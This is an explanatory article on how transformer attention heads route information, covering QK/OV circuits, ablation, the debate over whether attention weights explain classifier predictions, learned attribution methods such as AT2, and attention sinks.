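# Reading attention patterns as information routing in transformers

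## How an attention head moves information between tokens

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. To do this, it computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much each token draws on the others. Anyone with access to the model can plot these weights, and researchers often interpret a large weight between two tokens as a sign that information moves from one to the other. This interpretation is partly right, but how far it holds depends on the vectors that the weights multiply and on what later layers do with the result, neither of which the plots show.

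### Tokens and the residual stream

The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector that has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It then keeps one running vector for each position in the text, and each layer adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from the stream by multiplying the vector by a learned matrix, which picks out some directions and discards the rest, and they write to it by addition. Information therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

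Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and their outputs are added together. The feedforward part, also known as an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result back at that position. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary. The model turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

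### From scores to weights to output

An attention head multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query works like a search term, the key like a label for search terms to match, and the value like the content filed under that label. All three vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers each, so a head handles only a small part of the residual stream.

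To find out how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and divides by the square root of their length $d$. A causal mask then rules out every position after $i$, because a model that predicts the next token must not look ahead. The softmax function exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each by their total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i$$

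$A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. A head's attention pattern on a text is the grid of these weights. Every row sums to 1, so the first token, which has no earlier tokens to attend to, always has a weight of 1 on itself.

The head then averages the values with these weights and passes the average through an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the size of the residual stream:

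$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The model adds $h_i$ to $x_i$, and the head's work at that position is over.

### Where to attend and what to copy

The learned matrices in the formula affect the head's output only through two products. $W_Q^\top W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, is used to compute the attention weights, and $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, transforms the vectors being copied. The weights mix vectors across positions, while $W_O W_V$ acts on each vector separately and in the same way at every position, so the order of these two steps doesn't change the result. For a given attention weight, the vector a position receives from a source token therefore depends only on the source token's vector.

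An experimenter can check the separation by running a model twice, recording every attention pattern on the first run and forcing the model to use those patterns on the second, whatever else changes. If the model has only attention layers, and we ignore the rescaling of vectors that real models also perform, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear step was computing the attention patterns.

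The split between the QK and OV circuits causes visible errors in a model's predictions. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the QK circuit handles the pair of source token and current token, and the OV circuit handles the pair of source token and predicted token. No part of the head handles all three at once. A head that uses an earlier *keep* to make *mind* more likely after *in*, and *bay* more likely after *at*, must therefore also raise the probability of *keep … in bay* and *keep … at mind*. The researchers found errors of this kind frequently.

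In deeper models the two circuits remain separate functions, but both read from a residual stream that earlier heads have already written to. An earlier head can therefore change where a later head attends or what it copies.

### Why the weights invite a reading as routes

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information from one position to another. Feedforward layers and the unembedding work on one position at a time. A transformer with no layers can only guess the next token from the current one, as a table of word pairs would. If a model completes "The capital of France is" correctly, any information it uses from *France* must have reached the last position through attention, perhaps by way of other positions. Information about word order can also depend on attention. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, encodes positions with RoPE. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026)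 point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that RoPE alters only queries and keys and adds nothing to the residual stream.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) follows one such transfer in twelve language models. Tokenizers often split a word into pieces, which the model then has to recombine. In Layer 1, a few heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the position of the word's last piece. The feedforward layer at that position then combines the signal with the piece's own embedding. This division of labor between attention and the feedforward layer is what the architecture would lead one to expect.

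The weights are also explicit, and they look like shares of something because they are never negative and sum to 1. (State-space models such as Mamba, which carry the past forward in a fixed-size state, do not compute such weights.) *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) observes that an attention pattern can be plotted directly, whereas the value is a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. People therefore read the weights and overlook the values. This would be harmless if the values were roughly the same for every token, but they often differ.

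### Weight, contribution and effect

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The *weight* is the number $A_{ij}$. The *contribution* is the vector $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ that the head adds at position $i$ from token $j$. The *effect* is the change in the model's output from removing or altering a token, head or connection.

A toy example shows how they differ. A head writes to the last position of *The cat sat*, and its scores for the three tokens are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The residual stream has just two coordinates, and the OV circuit turns the three tokens into the vectors in the table. Everything after this head uses only the first coordinate, and the logit for *down* as the next word is twice that coordinate.

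| Token | Weight | Vector after the OV circuit | Contribution | Length of contribution | Drop in logit if the contribution goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The* | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| *cat* | 0.2 | (0, 5) | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| *sat* | 0.1 | (3, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

*The* has the largest attention weight but makes the smallest contribution, because its vector is tiny. The largest contribution comes from *cat*, but it has no effect because it lies entirely in a coordinate that no later component reads. The token with the smallest weight matters most for the prediction.

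The size of an effect also depends on what the experimenter removes. Deleting the contribution of *The* lowers the logit from 0.74 to 0.60. Preventing the head from attending to *The* instead raises the logit to 2, because the softmax redistributes the freed weight, increasing the weight on *cat* to 0.67 and on *sat* to 0.33. A token that contributes almost nothing can therefore still reduce the influence of other tokens by taking up attention weight.

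*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, by Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), examined how far weight and contribution diverge in BERT, a Google model from 2018 that reads text in both directions, by measuring the lengths of the vectors after the OV circuit. In an average head, the standard deviation of these lengths was 22 percent of the mean, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Going by the average figure, the weight is a reasonable first estimate of the contribution for most tokens. But the differences in length are systematic. The vectors tend to be short for very common words, and for punctuation and separator tokens they are shortest where the weight is largest, a pattern that also appears with attention sinks. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports a similar bias in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, where tokens with little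 attention can have much longer value vectors. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

Even long vectors may add little to a head's output, since vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel. A head whose values are 64 numbers long produces vectors that span at most 64 dimensions, however many tokens the text has. In a text of several hundred tokens, many of those vectors are therefore combinations of others, and weight can shift between tokens without changing the sum. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) proves that for texts with more tokens than the head has dimensions, infinitely many valid patterns, non-negative and summing to 1, generally give the same output. The paper also computes the part of BERT's patterns that does influence the output. This part matched the raw weights for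 texts under 64 tokens and resembled them less as texts grew longer. The queries and keys still determine a single pattern for any given input, but part of what a plot shows may have no effect downstream, and the texts people now give to models are far longer than 64 tokens.

Because the unembedding is linear, multiplying a contribution at the last position by a candidate token's unembedding vector gives the amount it adds to that token's logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as direct logit attribution. The method misses any effect that passes through later layers, which can be nearly all of it. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing early layers had large total effects although those layers had almost no direct effect. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped layers one at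 a time in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and found that skipping one in the second half of the network made little difference to the computation at later tokens, even though those layers still write to the residual stream.

### Ablation

Ablating part of a model means removing it or overwriting its output, then running the model again. The change in the model's output measures that part's effect.

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Common choices are zeros, an average over many inputs, or the component's output on a different input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the model into states it never enters in normal use, so the resulting damage is weak evidence of what the component normally does. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it was, because other components often make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

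Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation that covers both problems. They had four language models judge statements true or false, located the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, and turned the signal in those neurons down by degrees instead of deleting it. Let $\lambda$ be the remaining signal, with 1 for the untouched model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The support that a later component $r$ gives to the verdict then follows a straight line:

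$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope was already pushing against the verdict before the ablation. Ablation weakens that push, which looks like a repair if one compares only the component's output before and after. On this account, zero, mean and swap ablation remove different amounts of signal, so their results need not agree. The evidence comes mainly from one task and from components chosen for their link to words of truth and falsity, so it is unclear how widely the linear relationship holds. It is still a good reason to check which replacement produced any reported effect.

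### What a position holds in the higher layers

In the formula for a head, $x_j$ is the residual vector at position $j$. It is the embedding of the word at that position only at the bottom of the network. After one layer of attention it also includes information from other positions, and the next layer combines these already mixed vectors. A line from *it* to *dog* in a plot of layer 20 therefore connects two positions whose vectors contain information from more than those two words.

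Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT, using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each later vector. The median contribution from a position's own token was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth and last. By then, a different token was the largest contributor at 30 percent of positions. Yet a linear map followed by a search for the nearest match within the sentence recovered 93 percent of tokens from the last layer, so a vector can evidently be mostly context and still identify its own token.

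The vector at a token's position can hold information about much more than that token, and punctuation shows this most clearly. McCoy and colleagues took the vector at the period that closes a sentence, in seven language models, and trained a separate decoder to reproduce the sentence from it. The decoder reproduced every simple sentence, such as *The captain helped the baker*, and typically more than half of the complex ones word for word. A head that attends to such a period may therefore be collecting the content of the entire sentence.

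A decoder may be able to extract the sentence even if the model itself does not, but interventions can help test whether the model does. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) overwrote parts of short stories about people's likes and dislikes while holding the attention patterns fixed. Overwriting the values at the commas alone changed the model's sentiment output by 37 percent, about as much as overwriting the phrases before them (38 percent). This reliance on punctuation varies between models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) intervened on punctuation tokens and found them necessary in several layers of GPT-2, much less so in DeepSeek and not at all in Gemma.

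The content of a position's vector also changes with depth, since it starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing a prediction of the next one. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) decoded the vectors layer by layer and found that this change happens relatively deep in the network. A head near the top may therefore attend more to the model's prediction of what follows a word than to the word itself.

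The most detailed evidence on how much information about a word stays at that word's position comes from GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's internal vectors for an input with ones built from an explicit formula. In the version that worked best on all six of their tasks, each position encoded its own token and all earlier ones, each tagged with its role, and the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original. Editing the vectors at a word's position was nearly enough to make the model behave as if the input contained a different word. Editing only an adjective's position worked much less well for making the model behave as if the adjective belonged to the subject instead of the object, and they also had to change the traces the adjective had left at other positions. In this model, then, a head that attends to the position of *poet* can probably read the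 word's identity there, but it may need to read several positions to get who helped the poet or which adjective goes with which noun.

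## Attention weights as explanations of text classifiers

By 2019, papers on text classification often shaded the most attended words in an input text and presented them as the reason for the model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice and found it mostly unjustified. Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the tests had allowed far too much freedom in choosing alternative attention weights.

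Neither paper studied transformers. Their classifiers used a BiLSTM, a pair of recurrent networks that read the text word by word, one forwards and one backwards. Joining the two networks' states at word $t$ gives a vector $h_t$ that can reflect the whole text. A single attention layer then weighs these vectors, and a final layer turns the weighted average into a prediction:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b))}{\sum_s \exp(v^\top \tanh(W h_s + b))}, \qquad \hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

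The learned vector $v$ takes the place of the query and is the same for every text. Each word gets one weight, so each text has only one heatmap.

### Two criteria and three tests

Jain and Wallace held that attention weights should meet two requirements to be a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what the model computed. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction, because otherwise both sets would explain the prediction equally well. In one of their examples, a model scored a negative film review at 0.01, where 1 is fully positive, and attended strongly to *waste*. They found other weights that emphasized *was* instead and left the score at 0.01.

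The agreement test used Kendall's τ to compare the attention weights with each of two measures of word importance. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings have the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. The gradient measure estimates how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the change in output when the word is deleted and the model is run again.

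On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from film reviews, the average correlation with the gradient measure was 0.40 for negative predictions and 0.38 for positive ones. On posts about baseball and hockey from the 20 Newsgroups collection, it was 0.08 and 0.13. Correlations with leave-one-out were similar or slightly lower. But when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the gradient correlations rose to 0.69 on SST and about 0.65 on 20 Newsgroups.

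The difference between encoders suggests that the problem comes from mixing information across words, which the BiLSTM does and the simple encoder does not. The BiLSTM's vector at *waste* may contain information from any other word in the review, yet the heatmap assigns that vector's whole weight to *waste*.

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, so noise in the ranking of many irrelevant words could lower it. Jain and Wallace answered that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet that correlation was on average over 0.2 higher than the correlation of either measure with attention. They conceded that attention might still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words.

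The permutation test shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and took the median change in output. For many texts the output barely changed, even when a single word had held most of the weight. An exception was predicting from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient had diabetes, where shuffling changed the positive predictions a great deal, probably because a few words identify the condition.

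The last test searched for the most different weights that would still give the same prediction. In simplified form, the search solves

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two outputs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of weights differ, from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different words. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01 for classification, the search often found weights with a JSD close to 0.69. This was only slightly harder when the weights were concentrated, and positive diabetes cases were again an exception.

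Jain and Wallace noted that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth either, and that nobody has settled how high their correlation with attention should be. They also noted that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights that the search found. They limited their conclusions mainly to recurrent encoders and did not test translation or other tasks that generate text.

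*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) tested the narrower question of whether the weights at least rank the attention layer's own inputs by importance. It erased the vectors $h_t$ instead of words and found that the weights were only noisy predictors of the vectors' importance. Mixing inside the encoder therefore cannot be the only reason that attention weights fail to match the inputs' effects on the prediction.

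### What the reply disputed

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection was that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model, because training fits the weights, the vectors and the final layer to one another. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights separately for each text. They showed that other weights could take the place of the originals, but not that any trained model would produce them.

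They also argued that the existence of one explanation doesn't rule out others. A binary classifier reduces a text to a single number, and the average film review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words. Many different weightings of 179 vectors will produce the same number, so a search can be expected to find an alternative. On this view, attention still offers one explanation, and the search refutes only the claim that it is the only one.

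To check whether the classifiers needed attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained versions that weighted every word equally. The table lists their F1 scores, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, alongside the gradient correlations that Jain and Wallace reported for the two classes of each dataset.

| Dataset | τ with BiLSTM | τ with simple encoder | F1, learned weights | F1, uniform weights |
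|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On SST and the two news datasets, replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they dropped the news datasets from their later tests. So the weakest correlation in the original paper, on 20 Newsgroups, came from a classifier that barely benefited from learned attention weights. This doesn't explain the weak correlations on the other datasets, though. The correlation was only about 0.4 even on Diabetes,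 where attention helped most.

They next tested how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, the weights were similar across models. For negative diabetes cases, they already varied widely, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace's search had found there look less remarkable. But if retraining a model changes its heatmap and leaves its predictions much the same, a reader can learn little from the heatmap about why the model classified a particular patient as negative.

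### Guided classifiers and a trained adversary

To find out whether the weights carry any useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed them on a simpler model. This was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each word without seeing its neighbors and then averages the results using weights from elsewhere. They compared four sources of weights by the MLP's F1 score:

| Weights imposed on the MLP | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
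|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The MLP did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights pick out words that matter for the label. But this is only indirect evidence of how the BiLSTM reached its own answer.

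The adversary in the last row was their replacement for the text-by-text search. They trained a complete second model $a$ to match the predictions of the original model $b$ while moving its attention weights away, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. Since one set of parameters must now produce the weights for every text, the adversary has much less freedom. In one IMDb review, the original search moved all the weight onto a single arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary still spread it over several.

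Even so, the adversary reached an average JSD above 0.4 on all four datasets, with F1 scores on par with the original models. On SST, it could change its weights almost without limit and still match the original model's predictions just as closely. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though less so than the original search had suggested.

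The adversary's weights guided the MLP poorly on every dataset except Anemia, where most test cases are positive and a few words identify them. The paper interprets this as evidence that the adversarial weights are not equally good explanations. The IMDb figures also allow a less favorable reading. At the setting used for the table, the adversary scored 0.905 with a JSD of 0.615, but an MLP guided by its weights scored only 0.700. This is probably because a BiLSTM can spread information about its prediction over many positions, so it hardly matters where attention falls. An MLP cannot do this and needs the weights to favor the right words.

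Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted much of the original case. They found the correlation tests convincing. They also confirmed that adversarial weights exist for LSTM models on some tasks, and agreed that this should worry anyone who uses attention to find the one true explanation of a prediction.

### What counts as an explanation

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what an explanation is for. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is to people) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). A heatmap that highlights *waste* in a negative review is plausible whether or not the model relied on that word. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when legal decisions depend on it.

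The papers by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that looking for alternative weights is a sensible test if an explanation has to be faithful. If it only has to be plausible, the existence of other weights doesn't count against it, and the right test is to ask people whether they find it plausible, which Jain and Wallace did not do.

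Uniqueness is still a demanding standard. A review may contain two damning phrases, either of which would be enough for the model, and a heatmap that highlights only one would be incomplete but not wrong. Jain and Wallace recognized this problem and said that a model should highlight both. Their own example is harder to excuse this way because one heatmap highlights *was*, which gives no reason to dislike a film.

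*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if removing the parts it marks as important harms performance in proportion. This definition avoids the question of whether the explanation is unique. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model, because a heatmap alone cannot distinguish a cause from a correlate.

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) defended attention using information theory instead of interventions. They grouped the vectors $h_t$ by their attention rank across a dataset and estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output. With a BiLSTM and the attention formula given above, the ranking by attention closely matched the ranking by information, with an average weighted τ of 0.92. This figure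 fell by at most 0.09 under Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary. Scaled dot-product attention, the kind transformers use, showed much weaker agreement, averaging 0.45 across encoders. These are averages over many texts and don't show that the heatmap for a particular text is right. Wen and colleagues also point out that they linked the output to the hidden vectors, not to the input words.

### Why the task and the architecture matter

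Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, attributed the weak results to the choice of task. When a classifier takes a single text as input, its query never changes, so attention acts as a gate that scales each word's vector. Using uniform weights during both training and testing lowered the accuracy of such classifiers by about 0.5 percentage points on average. On SNLI, a dataset where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the same change lowered accuracy by 41.8 points, to about 34 percent, which is roughly chance for three labels. On one set of English–German translations, it lowered the score from 31.3 to about 21, and the score fell to about 2 when the weights were made uniform only after training.

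Part of the SNLI result follows from the model's design. The classifier receives only a weighted average of vectors from the first sentence, and the second sentence can influence it only by changing the weights. If the weights are uniform, the second sentence has no effect on the prediction. Attention is therefore necessary here, but the weights may still not rank words faithfully. The correlations that Jain and Wallace found on SNLI, between 0.36 and 0.42, were no better than those on SST.

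The same attention layer can also pass a faithfulness test on one kind of input and fail it on another. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) studied a detector of faked speech and found that its attention correlated with the effects of interventions at 0.62 for replayed recordings. For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant, although the attention map was numerically stable in both cases. The detector consistently attended to a branch of handcrafted acoustic cues on synthetic speech, yet removing that branch reduced its errors there.

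Transformers differ from these classifiers in ways that affect both sides of the 2019 argument. A BiLSTM carries information between words before its attention layer. In a transformer, attention itself carries that information, so the finding that uniform weights do almost as well has no obvious counterpart. The BiLSTM's attention layer also comes just before the output, so changing its weights affects only the output. In a transformer, changing an early layer's weights also alters attention in later layers, and self-repair may hide part of the effect.

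Transformers also produce many heatmaps instead of one. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention patterns for one text, and larger models produce many more. A common way to combine them into one map is to average over all heads. Other methods multiply the patterns through the layers (attention rollout) or account for the lengths of the value vectors. Brunner and colleagues' results for BERT show that two problems from 2019 remain. Each token's vector mixes in information from other tokens, and different attention weights can give the same output.

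### Learning which heads to trust

Heads do different jobs, so averaging them may bury the useful ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, treat each head's weights as a separate clue and learn from ablations how much each clue is worth. Their method, AT2, estimates which parts of a prompt influenced a generated sentence. The score of a source $s$, which may be a token or a whole sentence, is

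$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on the source, averaged over the generated tokens. Each head has one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, which stays the same for every text.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers made 32 random ablations of each of 2,000 examples, which took 64,000 runs of the model. Each ablation stopped every head in every layer from attending to about half of the sources. The researchers then chose the coefficients that maximized the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the probability of the original sentence. After this training, scoring a new text requires no ablations.

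They tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with summaries and questions about documents, and on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model whose final answers they traced back to its written thoughts. They measured how far the probability of the sentence fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 beat both plain averaging and gradients. It performed about as well as fitting a separate model to many ablations of each text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did badly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so they seem to capture something stable about each head.

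AT2 scores a text in less than half the time it takes to run the model once, so it is fast enough to use for cleaning up prompts. Using it to remove the least important passages from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two documents, improved the models' answers.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the correlation between predicted and actual ablation effects was 0.72 with learned coefficients. Averaging attention over all heads gave 0.40, only slightly better than the 0.31 from random scores. The best gradient-based method reached 0.71 but took about a hundred times as long as the learned coefficients.

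These results don't overturn the 2019 findings. An unadjusted attention map is still a poor guide, and turning the weights into a good one takes thousands of interventions. AT2 also predicts only which tokens matter, and a high coefficient doesn't show that a head carried the information itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that their scores miss interactions between tokens, such as when either of two sentences would be enough on its own. They add that attention helps produce the whole distribution over next tokens. A model that assigns similar probabilities to *cat* and *dog* will probably attend to evidence for both, whichever word it produces.

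### Shifting attention and watching the output

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, took the opposite approach and increased attention to chosen tokens to see whether predictions improved. They used text-generating models, from GPT-2 to LLaMA-3.2-3B. In all of them, the average weight on an earlier token falls steeply with distance and then levels off. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help make up for this drop by collecting context and passing it on.

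To test this, they added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every such token, in all heads and layers, before the softmax. They first checked that attention had moved, which many earlier studies had not done. With $\delta = 2$, the average weight on these tokens at a distance of five positions rose by 16 to 24 percent, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta.

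The models made little use of the extra attention. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse beyond 40, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without determining how well it performs.

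In another experiment, they inserted new commas at likely clause boundaries. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, this lowered the probability of a target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words. They suggest that a new comma gives the model another position in which to gather context, whereas the bias only makes it attend more to existing positions. That account is incomplete, because a bias in every layer also changes the context gathered at those positions. The two kinds of insertion also differed in placement, since the random words went into random places.

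They also asked whether models whose attention falls faster are worse at recalling a fact among three distractors. They say no, but at 80 tokens, a steeper fall went with worse recall across OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and GPT-2. OPT had lost 82 percent of its attention and ranked the right name first in 84 percent of trials. LLaMA had lost 90 percent and succeeded in 58.5 percent, and GPT-2 had lost 92 percent and scored below chance. Within OPT and LLaMA, recall improved with distance while attention fell, which supports their view, but the spacing between the facts also changed.

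The case against average attention therefore rests mainly on the bias experiment, which has its own gaps. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift only at a distance of five tokens, although some of the most important null results concern distances of 40 to 90. All the models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and the texts were English Wikipedia articles cut to 512 tokens. The lack of improvement is also as much evidence against the idea that function words relay context as it is against the idea that attention is a route. The most important gap is that the bias treated all heads alike, whereas AT2 works because it treats them differently. Dangal and Shakya list biasing selected heads among the experiments they have not yet tried.

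## Tokens that receive much attention and contribute little

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token gets the most attention in 98 percent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. This token is often just a marker for the start of the text. Similarly, BERT's early heads attend heavily to the start marker, its middle heads to the separator between passages, and its deep heads to periods. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. On an attention plot, a sink appears as a bright vertical stripe, because nearly every position attends to it whatever the text is about.

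Sinks can also appear later in a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines long reasoning texts in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Uninformative tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved normally up to layer 22, where a feedforward layer turned their vectors toward the first token's vector and they began to act as sinks too. Such secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers. They also appeared in several Qwen models, but not in Llama 3.1 or Phi-4. An attention plot can therefore still contain sinks after its first column is removed.

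### Why softmax produces sinks

Because softmax weights sum to 1, a head that attends to opening brackets still has to distribute all its attention when the text contains none. If it spread the attention evenly, it would add an average of unrelated values to the residual stream. It can avoid this by giving a high score to a token that is always available and whose value vector is close to zero. In a left-to-right model, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to.

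The sink's weight then works as a volume control. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this by setting the sink's value to zero, which the paper treats as an approximation. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score before the softmax, and let token 0 be the sink. The head's output is

$$h_i \approx (1 - A_{i0}) \sum_{j \ge 1} \tilde A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j, \qquad 1 - A_{i0} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j \ge 1} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{i0}\Big)$$

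where $\tilde A_{ij}$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the sink's score is 5 and twenty other tokens score 0. The sink takes 88 percent of the attention, and the head passes on only 12 percent of the average of the other values. If one of the twenty now scores 7, the sink's share falls to 12 percent and the head passes on 88 percent, nearly all of it from the matching token.

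*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to many different tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia text. The paper also analyzes a simple task in which a model must act when a trigger appears and otherwise do nothing. It proves that any one-layer softmax model that solves this task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the sink at every position without a trigger. For models with more layers, the proof guarantees this only in at least one layer and at some position. A model that replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that can output exact zeros, can solve the task without a sink.

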